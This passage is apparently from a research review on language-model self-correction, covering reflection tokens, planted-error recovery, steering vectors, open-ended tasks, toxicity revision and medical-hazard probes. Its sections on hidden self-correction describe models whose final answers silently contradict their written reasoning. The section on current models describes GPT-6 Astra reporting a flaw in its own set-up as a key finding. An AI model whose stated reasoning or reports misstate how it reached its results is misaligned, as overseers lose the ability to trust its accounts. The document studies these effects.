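Models produced more candidate answers on easy datasets than on hard ones, and reached the first one earlier. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. The table suggests a milder conclusion, at least for Qwen3-8B, which used a larger share of its tokens for reflection on the easy MATH500 problems but almost twice as many reflection tokens on AIME 2025. On both datasets, accuracy rose by about one point for every 1,000 tokens of reflection.

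The definition of reflection also excludes corrections a model makes before it first states an answer. If the model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the fix counts as part of the first try. The study shows that reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have stated it, but it can't show how often they correct themselves before then.

### What models learn from examples of reflection

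Models trained on long chains of thought do better, which is odd if reflection changes so few answers. To investigate, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on chains of thought from other models. They made six training sets by cutting the chains off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens and contained only correct solutions.

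Models trained on six candidate answers per problem scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new ones. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising the accuracy of their first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3.

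Training models on examples of successful correction didn't teach them to correct their answers either. For about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one chain of thought that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the proportion of corrective chains in the training data from 0% to 100%. After training, when a model's candidate answer was wrong, its next one was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the proportion of corrective chains increased. Five further attempts at 5% each would still fix about 23% of errors if they were independent, but that would be repeated guessing more than skilled correction.

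This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that fine-tuning on chains of thought made Llama much better at correcting errors in its own turn. The results probably differ because Tsui planted mistakes that Llama could often detect when a user made them, while Kang and colleagues counted mistakes the models had made themselves, on problems they may not have been able to solve.

### Corrections that don't appear in the reasoning

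A model can also reach a wrong conclusion in its chain of thought and then give the right answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, call this hidden self-correction. They studied it in Qwen3-4B and in 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

For each question in GSM8K and MATH500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought that ended with an arithmetic error, and the model being tested continued from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted opening claims that 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B used the 6 to calculate that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning any mistake.

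The R1 models did this in 55% to 77% of the GSM8K cases and 41% to 58% of the MATH500 cases. They openly corrected the error in their reasoning in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly much more often, in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH500 cases. It corrected the error silently in about 20% of the GSM8K cases. For MATH500, Phan and colleagues give two different figures for silent correction, which put the rate between 6% and 11%. The experiments don't explain why the two families differ.

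Hidden self-correction may occur because the models had memorised the answers to these well-known questions, or because they solved the problem again without using the chain of thought. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the set-up. The table shows how often the final answer was right despite wrong reasoning.

| Condition (GSM8K) | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
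| Original | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Problems rewritten with new numbers and names | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Question removed from the prompt | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Reasoning ends straight after the planted error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

The rewritten problems are convincing evidence against memorisation. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos's oranges, with a different answer. The models recovered about as often on the rewritten problems as on the originals, or more often.

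The evidence that the model isn't just solving the problem again is weaker. Even with the question removed, the chain of thought usually repeats its numbers. In the egg problem, it still says that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins, so the model can add them correctly while writing up its solution, even if it hasn't detected the error in the earlier sum. A stricter test would remove the question and insert only the wrong total (that Janet uses 6 eggs), so that the model had nothing to add up. If the final answer was still right, recalculation could not explain it.

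Adding "Wait" made the R1 models openly correct more of the GSM8K errors, but it could also prompt a check that corrected nothing. In the egg problem, R1-32B wrote after the added word that something didn't seem right and that it would double-check, then repeated that Janet uses 6 eggs and got $20 again. The correct $18 appeared only in the final answer.

Models also recover from planted slips much more easily than from their own mistakes. When Phan and colleagues let the models reason normally, the final answer rarely corrected a wrong conclusion. Their figures imply that it did so for 5% to 11% of wrong conclusions on GSM8K and 0% to 9% on MATH500. On GSM8K, R1-32B's final answer corrected a wrong conclusion in 0.5% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in another 0.5%, so accuracy did not improve overall. One would expect this if the model redoes the calculation in its final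 write-up, because redoing a calculation fixes slips but not misunderstandings.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states that produces hidden self-correction. They ran each model on 1,000 training questions, once normally and once with a planted error from which it recovered, and both runs ended with the right answer. The direction, called the critique vector, is the average difference in hidden states between the recovered answer and the normal one.

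Converting this vector into scores for words puts "Wait", "but" and "however" among the top words for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" among those for Qwen3-4B. These words are consistent with a signal that something is wrong, but the vector might only mark the presence of a faulty chain of thought, since only one of the two sets of runs contained planted errors.

Phan and colleagues checked this by applying a linear probe, which they had trained to separate the two kinds of run, to new runs in which the model had *not* recovered from the planted error. The probe labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with over 98% of the real recoveries. It does respond to recovery, but not only to recovery, or it would have rejected most of the failures. A new probe, trained to tell recoveries from failures when both contained planted errors, reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K.

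Even that result has another possible explanation. When a model recovers from an error in its chain of thought, its final answer contradicts the earlier text, whereas the answer agrees with that text if the model fails to recover. The probe may therefore detect this contradiction, which would appear even if the model had recalculated the answer without noticing any error.

Steering is better evidence that the direction matters. The models read worked solutions from two benchmarks and had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. Adding the critique vector raised accuracy by 1.3 to 7.3 points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.1 points. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. In Hu's experiments, steering had mainly changed how often models revised. Here it seems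 to have slightly improved their judgement as well, because a score that combines faulty and correct solutions also rose each time. However, Qwen3-4B wrongly rejected a few more correct solutions.

The effect on recovery from planted errors was larger. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 77% of the time without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added, and slightly over 50% with it subtracted. The benefit on ordinary problems is harder to judge. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 62.9%, but it scored 96.0% on GSM8K elsewhere in the study. Something else in the steering test must have lowered its score, and the vector may have offset part of that loss without making the model better at mathematics. Phan and colleagues also point out that a vector derived from arithmetic slips can't supply knowledge a model lacks.

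### Where backtracking comes from

Reasoning models often abandon one line of thought and try another, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether training creates this ability or builds on something already in the base model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

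Ward and colleagues had the distilled model write 300 chains of thought, and GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked. Both models then read these texts. To get a direction, Ward and colleagues averaged the layer 10 hidden states from just before each backtrack and subtracted the average across the text. The best position was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. A direction from that position can't depend on the word "Wait", because the model hasn't written it yet.

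Adding the direction from the base model to the distilled model's hidden states made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the distilled model's own direction worked about as well. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The two directions were similar (cosine about 0.74). Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that training on chains of thought connects it to backtracking.

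The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the score of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, which Ward and colleagues could not identify. It is present throughout ordinary text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is strong, so they suspect it is one of several signals that work together. The experiment covers only one pair of models. It also measures how often the distilled model wrote words of doubt, not whether the doubt was justified, so more backtracking could just as easily mean more reflections that confirm an earlier answer.

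It does fit the evidence from OLMo-2, which could correct some planted errors before it was trained as an assistant. Both results suggest that training on chains of thought uses abilities that models already partly have.

Models can backtrack without putting their reasoning into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons by updating its hidden states over many steps, without writing a chain of thought. Decoding the model's preferred answer after each step shows when that answer changes. In 32% of cases, the model preferred one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another for at least three steps and kept it. Its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest.

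That comparison uses different questions, so it doesn't prove that switching caused the higher accuracy. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence. In 72% of them, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so at most 28% abandoned a right answer. Since 52% ended on the right answer, accuracy on these questions must have risen by at least 24 points between the early preference and the final answer. An early preference may be closer to a half-finished calculation than to an answer the model would have given, but the result shows that internal switching can help. In the "Are you sure?" experiments, however, Llama models switched more between layers when asked to recheck and often ended up wrong.

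### Tasks without a single right answer

Mathematics gives a model an unusually good chance to check its own work. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a more open task with clear rules. The models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people think past an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

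Each model had to supply four clear, fairly simple questions, each with only one right answer and a tempting wrong one. None could come from an existing version of the test. The model had to invent the questions in half of the 64 sessions and find existing trick questions in the other half. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found a violation. The model then learned which questions had failed, explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

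The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. The judges told the model which questions to replace, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. They also kept every question that had passed, so the score could not fall. Of the retries that failed, 85.4% broke the same kind of rule as before, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. The chance rate is high because a few kinds of failure, mostly copying or lightly rewording known test questions, were very common.

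Weatherhead and colleagues argue that most of the improvement came from having another attempt. The success rates support this for one half of the experiment. When models had to invent questions, 17.2% of first attempts and about 13% of retries passed. When they had to find existing questions, 28.9% of first attempts and about 44% of retries passed, so the feedback does seem to have helped there. The models' written advice added little, since telling them only to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

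Reasoning models did not clearly gain more from reflection than other models. Weatherhead and colleagues write that reasoning models gained less, but the paper's results for individual models give an average gain of about 22 points for both groups.

One of o4-mini's failures shows that a written check can miss an obvious error. The model chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, and wrote that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test, although it is one of the original questions. After learning that the question had failed, the model submitted it again with the same justification. Models can list the original questions when asked, so this looks like another case of a model not using what it knows.

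### What current models do

The models in these studies are small or more than a year old. Current models are far more capable but still seem to have trouble reviewing open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. On the research tasks, they tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model that overrates its draft has little reason to change it.

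In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran in an earlier round of the same tests. The experiment allowed the models being tested too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The calculations were correct, so to catch the mistake it needed to check its set-up rather than its arithmetic.

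Models do better when a task provides feedback. Epoch AI has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. Since then, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have become the first models to improve substantially over ten games, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. The models received external feedback from the outcome of each game, so they did not have to judge their own play unaided.

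## How simple and complex tasks are compared

Most of the experiments so far used short questions with one right answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested self-correction on three longer tasks and concluded that models fail on them in human-like ways, such as overthinking. That would mean simple and complex tasks need different explanations, but the comparison is hard to interpret because they changed much more than the complexity of the task. Later work on logic puzzles and toxic text shows more clearly which tasks suit self-correction.

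### Chores, documents and programs

Zhang and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 134 household chores in a text game, 100 HotpotQA questions with the relevant Wikipedia text, and 161 programming exercises from HumanEval. In the game, the model types commands such as "go to armchair 1" and the game describes the result. After each first attempt, successful or not, the model wrote a review of the attempt and then tried again. The yes/no questions had no review step, according to the earlier version of the paper.

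Converting their percentages into counts gives these results:

| Task | Model | Right at first | Overturned | Repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores (134) | o1-mini | 13 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Chores | GPT-4o | 47 | 36 | 8 | 19 |
| Chores | GPT-3.5 | 17 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Questions (100) | o1-mini | 66 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Questions | GPT-4o | 67 | 12 | 10 | 65 |
| Questions | GPT-3.5 | 61 | 12 | 6 | 55 |
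| Programs (161) | o1-mini | 135 | 20 | 13 | 128 |
| Programs | GPT-4o | 128 | 28 | 17 | 117 |
| Programs | GPT-3.5 | 99 | 28 | 11 | 82 |

On the HotpotQA questions, the accuracies before and after revision imply repair rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues report 12.0% and 20.5%, so at least one of the published figures for each model must be wrong.

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine cases. On questions and programs, the newer models overturned a smaller share of their right answers than GPT-3.5 did. On the chores, o1-mini overturned 12 of its 13 successes (92.3%), while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had almost identical rates (76.6% and 76.5%). Zhang and colleagues write that the pattern reverses on the chores, and they attribute the reversal to human-like biases in more advanced models. But with 13 successes, the 95% confidence interval for o1-mini's rate runs from about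 67% to 99%, which includes the rates of both other models.

Some of these losses would probably occur even without reflection. If a model completes one chore in ten partly by luck, it will usually fail when it repeats a chore it got right. But luck alone would leave the total number of successes about the same, and the total across the three models fell from 77 to 31, so something about the second attempt made the models worse.

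### Three labels for the failures

Zhang and colleagues could not use their earlier methods to study failures on complex tasks. The Llama models, which they had studied with the tuned lens, were not good enough at these tasks, and PACT could not score long answers from OpenAI's models. Instead, they read what the models wrote during the tasks and sorted the failures into three patterns, which they named after human cognitive biases.

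*Overthinking* means reasoning at length without taking the right action. In the game, a model can write a line that begins with "think" in place of a command. When told to clean a cloth and put it on the countertop, the model succeeded on its first attempt by mixing thoughts and actions, but got stuck writing one thought after another on its second. GPT-4o averaged 7.4 "think" lines when it failed and 2.6 when it succeeded. The averages were 15.4 and 5.3 for o1-mini, and 9.8 and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

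*Cognitive overload* means that a model loses track of a detail in a long prompt. In a game where a model had to put away a bar of soap, it wrote "in" instead of the required "in/on", although its prompt contained the correct form. The prompts in failed cases were 4.4 to 6.1 times as long as those in normal cases.

*Perfectionism bias* means spoiling a success by trying to improve on it. In one game, a model put two pillows on a sofa one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to pick up both at once, which the game does not allow. Outputs in failed cases were 1.7 to 3.1 times as long as normal.

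Zhang and colleagues attributed 49.0% of the failures to perfectionism, 33.3% to overload and 17.6% to overthinking. These percentages would fit 25, 17 and 9 cases out of 51, so the sample may be small compared with the 167 overturned answers in the table above. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether two people reading the same log would choose the same label.

None of the three markers shows that the named bias caused the failure. A model that is making no progress may take more turns, and so write more of every kind of line, including "think" lines. The share of lines that were thoughts would be a better measure. Prompt length is more fundamentally flawed as a marker, because the prompt for a second attempt adds the model's review to the original task and so is longer whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A test for overload would have to compare successful and failed second attempts.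 The average prompt in GPT-3.5's overload cases also filled only about a quarter of the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process. GPT-4o's average output lengths were 2.8 and 8.5, presumably in words or tokens. Those are far too short for a household log or a program, so they probably come from the HotpotQA questions alone.

The labels describe behaviour, and a different label would often fit just as well. In one programming exercise, the model had to count the even and odd digits of a number, in that order, and its first program was right. The exercise gave (1, 0) as the example answer for −2, which has one even digit and no odd ones. On review, the model misread this as the odd count followed by the even count and swapped the order. Zhang and colleagues call this perfectionism because the model was trying to match the example more closely, but it could equally be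 called a misreading.

In the soap example, explaining the internal cause would require knowing whether the model had lost the "in/on" rule or failed to use it, which the written log can't show. A probe could test whether the model's hidden states still represented the rule when it wrote "in".

### Ten yes/no examples

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuning remedy carries over to the three longer tasks. They had trained GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten yes/no conversations in which the model keeps its right answer after being asked "Are you sure?" The table gives counts before and after fine-tuning, again calculated from their percentages.

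| Task | Model | Overturned | Repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | GPT-4o | 36 → 32 | 8 → 5 | 19 → 20 |
| Chores | GPT-3.5 | 13 → 7 | 6 → 14 | 10 → 24 |
| Questions | GPT-4o | 12 → 4 | 10 → 5 | 65 → 68 |
| Questions | GPT-3.5 | 12 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 55 → 59 |
| Programs | GPT-4o | 28 → 9 | 17 → 14 | 117 → 133 |
| Programs | GPT-3.5 | 28 → 25 | 11 → 20 | 82 → 94 |

Results after revision improved in all six cases, although GPT-4o completed only one more chore. Ten yes/no questions can't have taught the models anything about chores or programming, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a habit of changing answers on request rather than from missing knowledge. This is the study's best evidence that failures on simple and complex tasks share a cause.

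The possibility that fine-tuning taught the models to repeat their answers fits the results for GPT-4o better than those for GPT-3.5. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o changed fewer right answers and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones, as this explanation predicts. But GPT-3.5 corrected its mistakes on more than twice as many chores as before and nearly twice as many programs, which learning to repeat an answer does not explain. The training may have had some other effect, such as making the model write less and act sooner. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated conversations would show how much of the improvement depends on the content of the examples.

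### What else changes with the task

Going from success to failure on a chore is different from changing a correct "yes" to "no". With the yes/no questions, the model's first answer stays in the conversation, and the model can keep it by repeating one word. With the chores, the prompt for the second attempt includes the model's written plan but not the steps of its first attempt, so the model has to do the whole chore again. In one example, the model had put both pillows on the sofa, and its review correctly stated that it had succeeded and should use the same method again. On the second attempt, it failed to carry out this plan. It tried to put a pillow on the sofa before walking over to it, and later tried to take the other pillow from the armchair without going back.

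The wording of the review prompt may also have hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues removed a sentence telling the model that its attempt had failed, because that would be external feedback. But the prompt still asked for a new plan that refers to "specific actions that you should have taken", and there are no such actions after a success. This wording resembles the instruction to "find problems", which lowered accuracy sharply in earlier experiments.

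The programming results may reflect external feedback rather than intrinsic self-correction. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe running the model's code and giving it the test results before it revises. This feedback may explain why o1-mini and GPT-4o repaired about half of their wrong programs, a much higher rate than on the other two tasks. It would also make the 76 overturned programs more surprising, because the models would have rewritten working code after seeing its test results.

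On the HotpotQA questions, some answers counted as overturned were still right in substance. Asked for the first name of a businessman's father, the model first answered "Lester", then changed this to the father's full name on the grounds that a fuller answer would be better. In the other two examples, "Stone Brewing" became "Stone Brewing Co." and a correct "Yes" became a full sentence. The scoring counted all three as failures, and they are the only examples Zhang and colleagues give for this task. They show a problem with following the expected format, but not a loss of knowledge or a failure of reasoning.

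Even if a model behaved in exactly the same way on both kinds of task, its scores would differ. Switching a wrong yes/no answer always corrects it, but on an open task the new answer may be wrong too. Suppose a model starts at 70% and replaces 30% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. On yes/no questions, it overturns 21 right answers out of 70 and repairs 9 wrong ones out of 30, which leaves 58%. On an open task where only one in five replacements for a wrong answer is right, it repairs about 2, which leaves 51%. (The difference can also go the other way, because a rewritten program may still work, whereas a switched "yes" cannot still be right.)

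Zhang and colleagues also used different methods for the simple and complex tasks. Written logs can't show how a model's preferred answer changes from layer to layer, and one-word replies are too short to contain overthinking. They suspect that prompt bias affects the complex tasks too, but they couldn't test this. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the method by letting models write out their reasoning on yes/no questions, then reading those logs the same way as the logs from complex tasks.

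### The same models on easy-to-check tasks

Stav and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in June 2026. They scored the same models on several tasks, chosen for the different ways a second look might help. Answers to their logic puzzles are the easiest to check. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and the model has to find values that satisfy them all. One puzzle with 19 variables and 40 conditions has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations of values, but checking any one of them only requires going through the 40 conditions.

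The table compares these puzzles with the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which need expert knowledge. It gives counts calculated from Stav and colleagues' percentages for the four models they used on both tasks.

| Model | Puzzles: overturned | Puzzles: repaired | Expert questions: overturned | Expert questions: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 5 of 81 | 76 of 153 | 12 of 19 | 18 of 181 |
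| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 177 | 42 of 57 | 17 of 22 | 22 of 178 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 of 184 | 34 of 50 | 17 of 27 | 30 of 173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 of 142 | 53 of 92 | 17 of 33 | 31 of 167 |

On the puzzles, the models changed about 1% of their right answers and corrected 58% of their wrong ones. On the expert questions, they changed 62% of their right answers and corrected 14% of their wrong ones. Prompts that make a model more likely to change its answers usually raise both rates. Since the models corrected a much larger share of wrong answers on the puzzles while changing a much smaller share of right ones, they must have been much better at identifying wrong answers there. They can do this reliably by checking each answer against the puzzle's conditions.

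These tasks also differ in ways other than ease of checking. The four models got only 10% to 17% of the expert questions right at first, so many of those right answers were probably guesses, which a model can easily abandon. For the puzzles, the revision prompt told the model to check every condition one by one, but the first prompt did not. If it had, the models might have caught some of their mistakes on the first attempt. The results show that models can check these puzzles well, but not that they need a second pass to do it.

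Stav and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it takes. The two models' ratings agreed closely. Stav and colleagues then compared the ratings with the average gain from self-correction, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The gain tended to be larger for tasks whose answers are easier to check (0.65) and for tasks that take more reasoning (0.54). It was almost unrelated to accuracy on the first attempt (0.05), so differences in difficulty alone don't explain the pattern.

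These correlations have many exceptions. Logic puzzles about who owns or does what ("zebra puzzles") gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a middling score of 36 for ease of checking. Completing sequences of brackets scored highest for ease of checking, at 83, but gained only 3.1 points. Film recommendations scored near the bottom on both scales and lost 4.3 points. The individual figures are imprecise because each model answered only about 40 questions of each kind.

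The correlation with reasoning could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the two prompts differed. On the open-ended questions, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact word or number, while the revision prompt said that it could think step by step. A model that reasons step by step only on its second attempt will gain most on tasks that need reasoning, even if reviewing its first answer doesn't help. Humanity's Last Exam provides a fairer test because both of its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy there rose by 2.5 to 7 points for the four models above, and the rise was statistically significant for DeepSeek and Gemini.

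Stav and colleagues used word games for tasks with no single right answer. In their version of Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. A guesser gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced only 38.4%, and its score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. Replacing fewer clues may not explain the improvement, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% and also improved. In Wordle and Hangman, the revision prompt attributed the model's guess to "another player". Models are more likely to change an answer when it is presented as someone else's, so gains in those two games may not apply when a model reviews work presented as its own.

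### Revising for tone

In moral self-correction, a model revises its answer to make it less toxic or biased. The request gives only a general aim, such as avoiding stereotypes. This usually works, even in small models that do badly when asked to recheck facts.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model completed sentence openings that tended to produce toxic text, then revised its completions to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". Average toxicity, scored by two automatic classifiers, fell by 42% to 73% after one revision, and further rounds added little. When the researchers instead asked for toxic revisions of harmless text, average toxicity rose from below 0.04 to between 0.60 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models made their text more or less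 toxic as requested, which they could do without first judging whether anything was wrong with it.

To see what the request does inside a model, Lee and colleagues measured how the hidden states change between the first completion and the revision:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}_i^{\,\text{revised}} - \bar{h}_i^{\,\text{first}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the average hidden state over all tokens of completion $i$, and $s$ is the average change over $N$ = 200 prompts. This shift was compared with an ordinary steering direction calculated from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic prompts. The two pointed partly the same way after a request for non-toxic text and in opposing directions after a request for toxic text. The match was weaker after a request to make the text more concise, and there was no match with random directions.

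They then added the shift to the hidden states while a model wrote its first completion, with no request to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the written request had. The comparison somewhat favors the shift, because they reported its best result across several layers and strengths. But it is still good evidence that adding the shift makes the text less toxic, and they used the same shift for every prompt.

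### Is moral self-correction superficial?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that a model can produce milder text without recognising or removing what was wrong with the original. They looked at how Mistral 7B revised 300 completions over several rounds. In 87% of cases, it tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. One completion reported that a footballer had called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". Over the next two rounds, the model added that many people found the remark insensitive and that the player had apologised, but it never removed the phrase. A classifier that scores the whole text may rate the longer version as less toxic because most of it is now mild. (Keeping the phrase may also be reasonable here, since the text is reporting what somebody said.)

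For their second argument, Liu and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on online comments and compared its weights with Mistral's hidden states. The best and worst rounds differed only slightly, at about 0.98 and 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the attention heads' outputs moved away from biased statements over the rounds, while the MLPs' outputs moved closer to them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the request redirects attention but doesn't change the stereotypes stored in the MLPs.

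However, a small change in similarity does not show that a correction is superficial. In another of their tests, the prompt gave the model the right answer. The model then answered every question correctly, yet its hidden states still resembled biased statements. This is expected because those statements mention the same people and situations as the questions. If the measure barely changes when a model's answers become perfect, it can't distinguish a superficial correction from a thorough one. Lee and colleagues' steering experiment also shows that a shift in the hidden states can strongly affect what a model writes. The copied phrases are better evidence that correction is superficial, though they come from one model.

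In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can recognise their own improvements. They showed a model two of its responses from different rounds and asked which was less toxic. Mistral 7B chose correctly less often than it had reduced the toxicity of its text. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because two mild responses may be so similar that even a good judge would struggle to choose between them. But the result agrees with the evidence that models can follow a request for milder text without evaluating their earlier text.

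The effect also seems to depend on the latest request. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers to questions about stereotypes stopped changing after one round, and toxicity levelled off after about six. When the researchers inserted a request for immoral text partway through, the hidden states immediately moved towards toxicity, even though all the earlier requests had been for harmless text. The researchers left reasoning tasks out of this analysis because it is disputed whether self-correction works on them.

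These results suggest why models can revise their tone but often fail to correct their facts, although none of the studies tests this explanation directly. Toxic texts all need to change in roughly the same direction, so a single general shift can improve them all. Correcting a wrong sum or a wrong capital city requires a change that depends on the question. A general shift can make the model less confident in its answer, but it will affect right answers as well as wrong ones.

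The multiple-choice questions about stereotypes fit this explanation. Liu, Qi and their colleagues used only questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". Asking Mistral 7B to avoid bias raised its accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%, and also letting it reason brought this to 99.3%. A general tendency to say "unknown" could produce these gains by itself. The dataset also has versions of these questions that give enough information to answer. If the same request lowered accuracy on those, it would suggest that the model had become more cautious without getting better at judging each case.

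A general shift can sometimes help with questions that have specific answers. Steering along the conversational-role direction and the critique vector helped models fix more planted arithmetic errors. The shift can't have contained the right numbers, because it was the same for every problem. It more likely prompted the models to redo the calculation, which works only if they can get it right. One way to test this would be to average the shift from successful revisions of arithmetic, add it while models answer new problems, and count how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it overturns.

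## Whether a readable error signal can be used to repair the answer

Several studies from 2026, two of them on medical questions, tried to correct a model's wrong answers using the same information in its hidden states that a probe can use to detect them. Most of their attempts failed.

### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 patient cases and asked whether each needed action. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of these and Steerling-8B caught 51. A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models catch more:

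- Steerling passes information through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose activations a researcher can overwrite. They overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into simpler features. They trained one on Qwen's layer 14 and set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught.
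- They subtracted Qwen's average hidden state for missed hazards from its average for caught ones, and added the difference at layer 22.
- They did the same at layer 23.

Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 method activation patching and the layer 23 method truthfulness steering, but both methods steer the model with the same kind of vector.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
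|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
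| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases that doctors wrote for the study. Switching hazard concepts *off* should not help a model notice hazards, and random concepts had much the same effect, so the fixes probably came from disturbing the model. The autoencoder changed no verdicts, but Basu and colleagues trained it on the text of just 400 cases, so its features may have been poor.

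Strong steering did better, with a net gain of 15 detected hazards at layer 23, but these counts leave out the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made Qwen flag everything as hazardous would also catch many of the missed hazards while losing few earlier detections. The false-alarm rate under steering would show whether Qwen had become better at distinguishing hazards from harmless cases.

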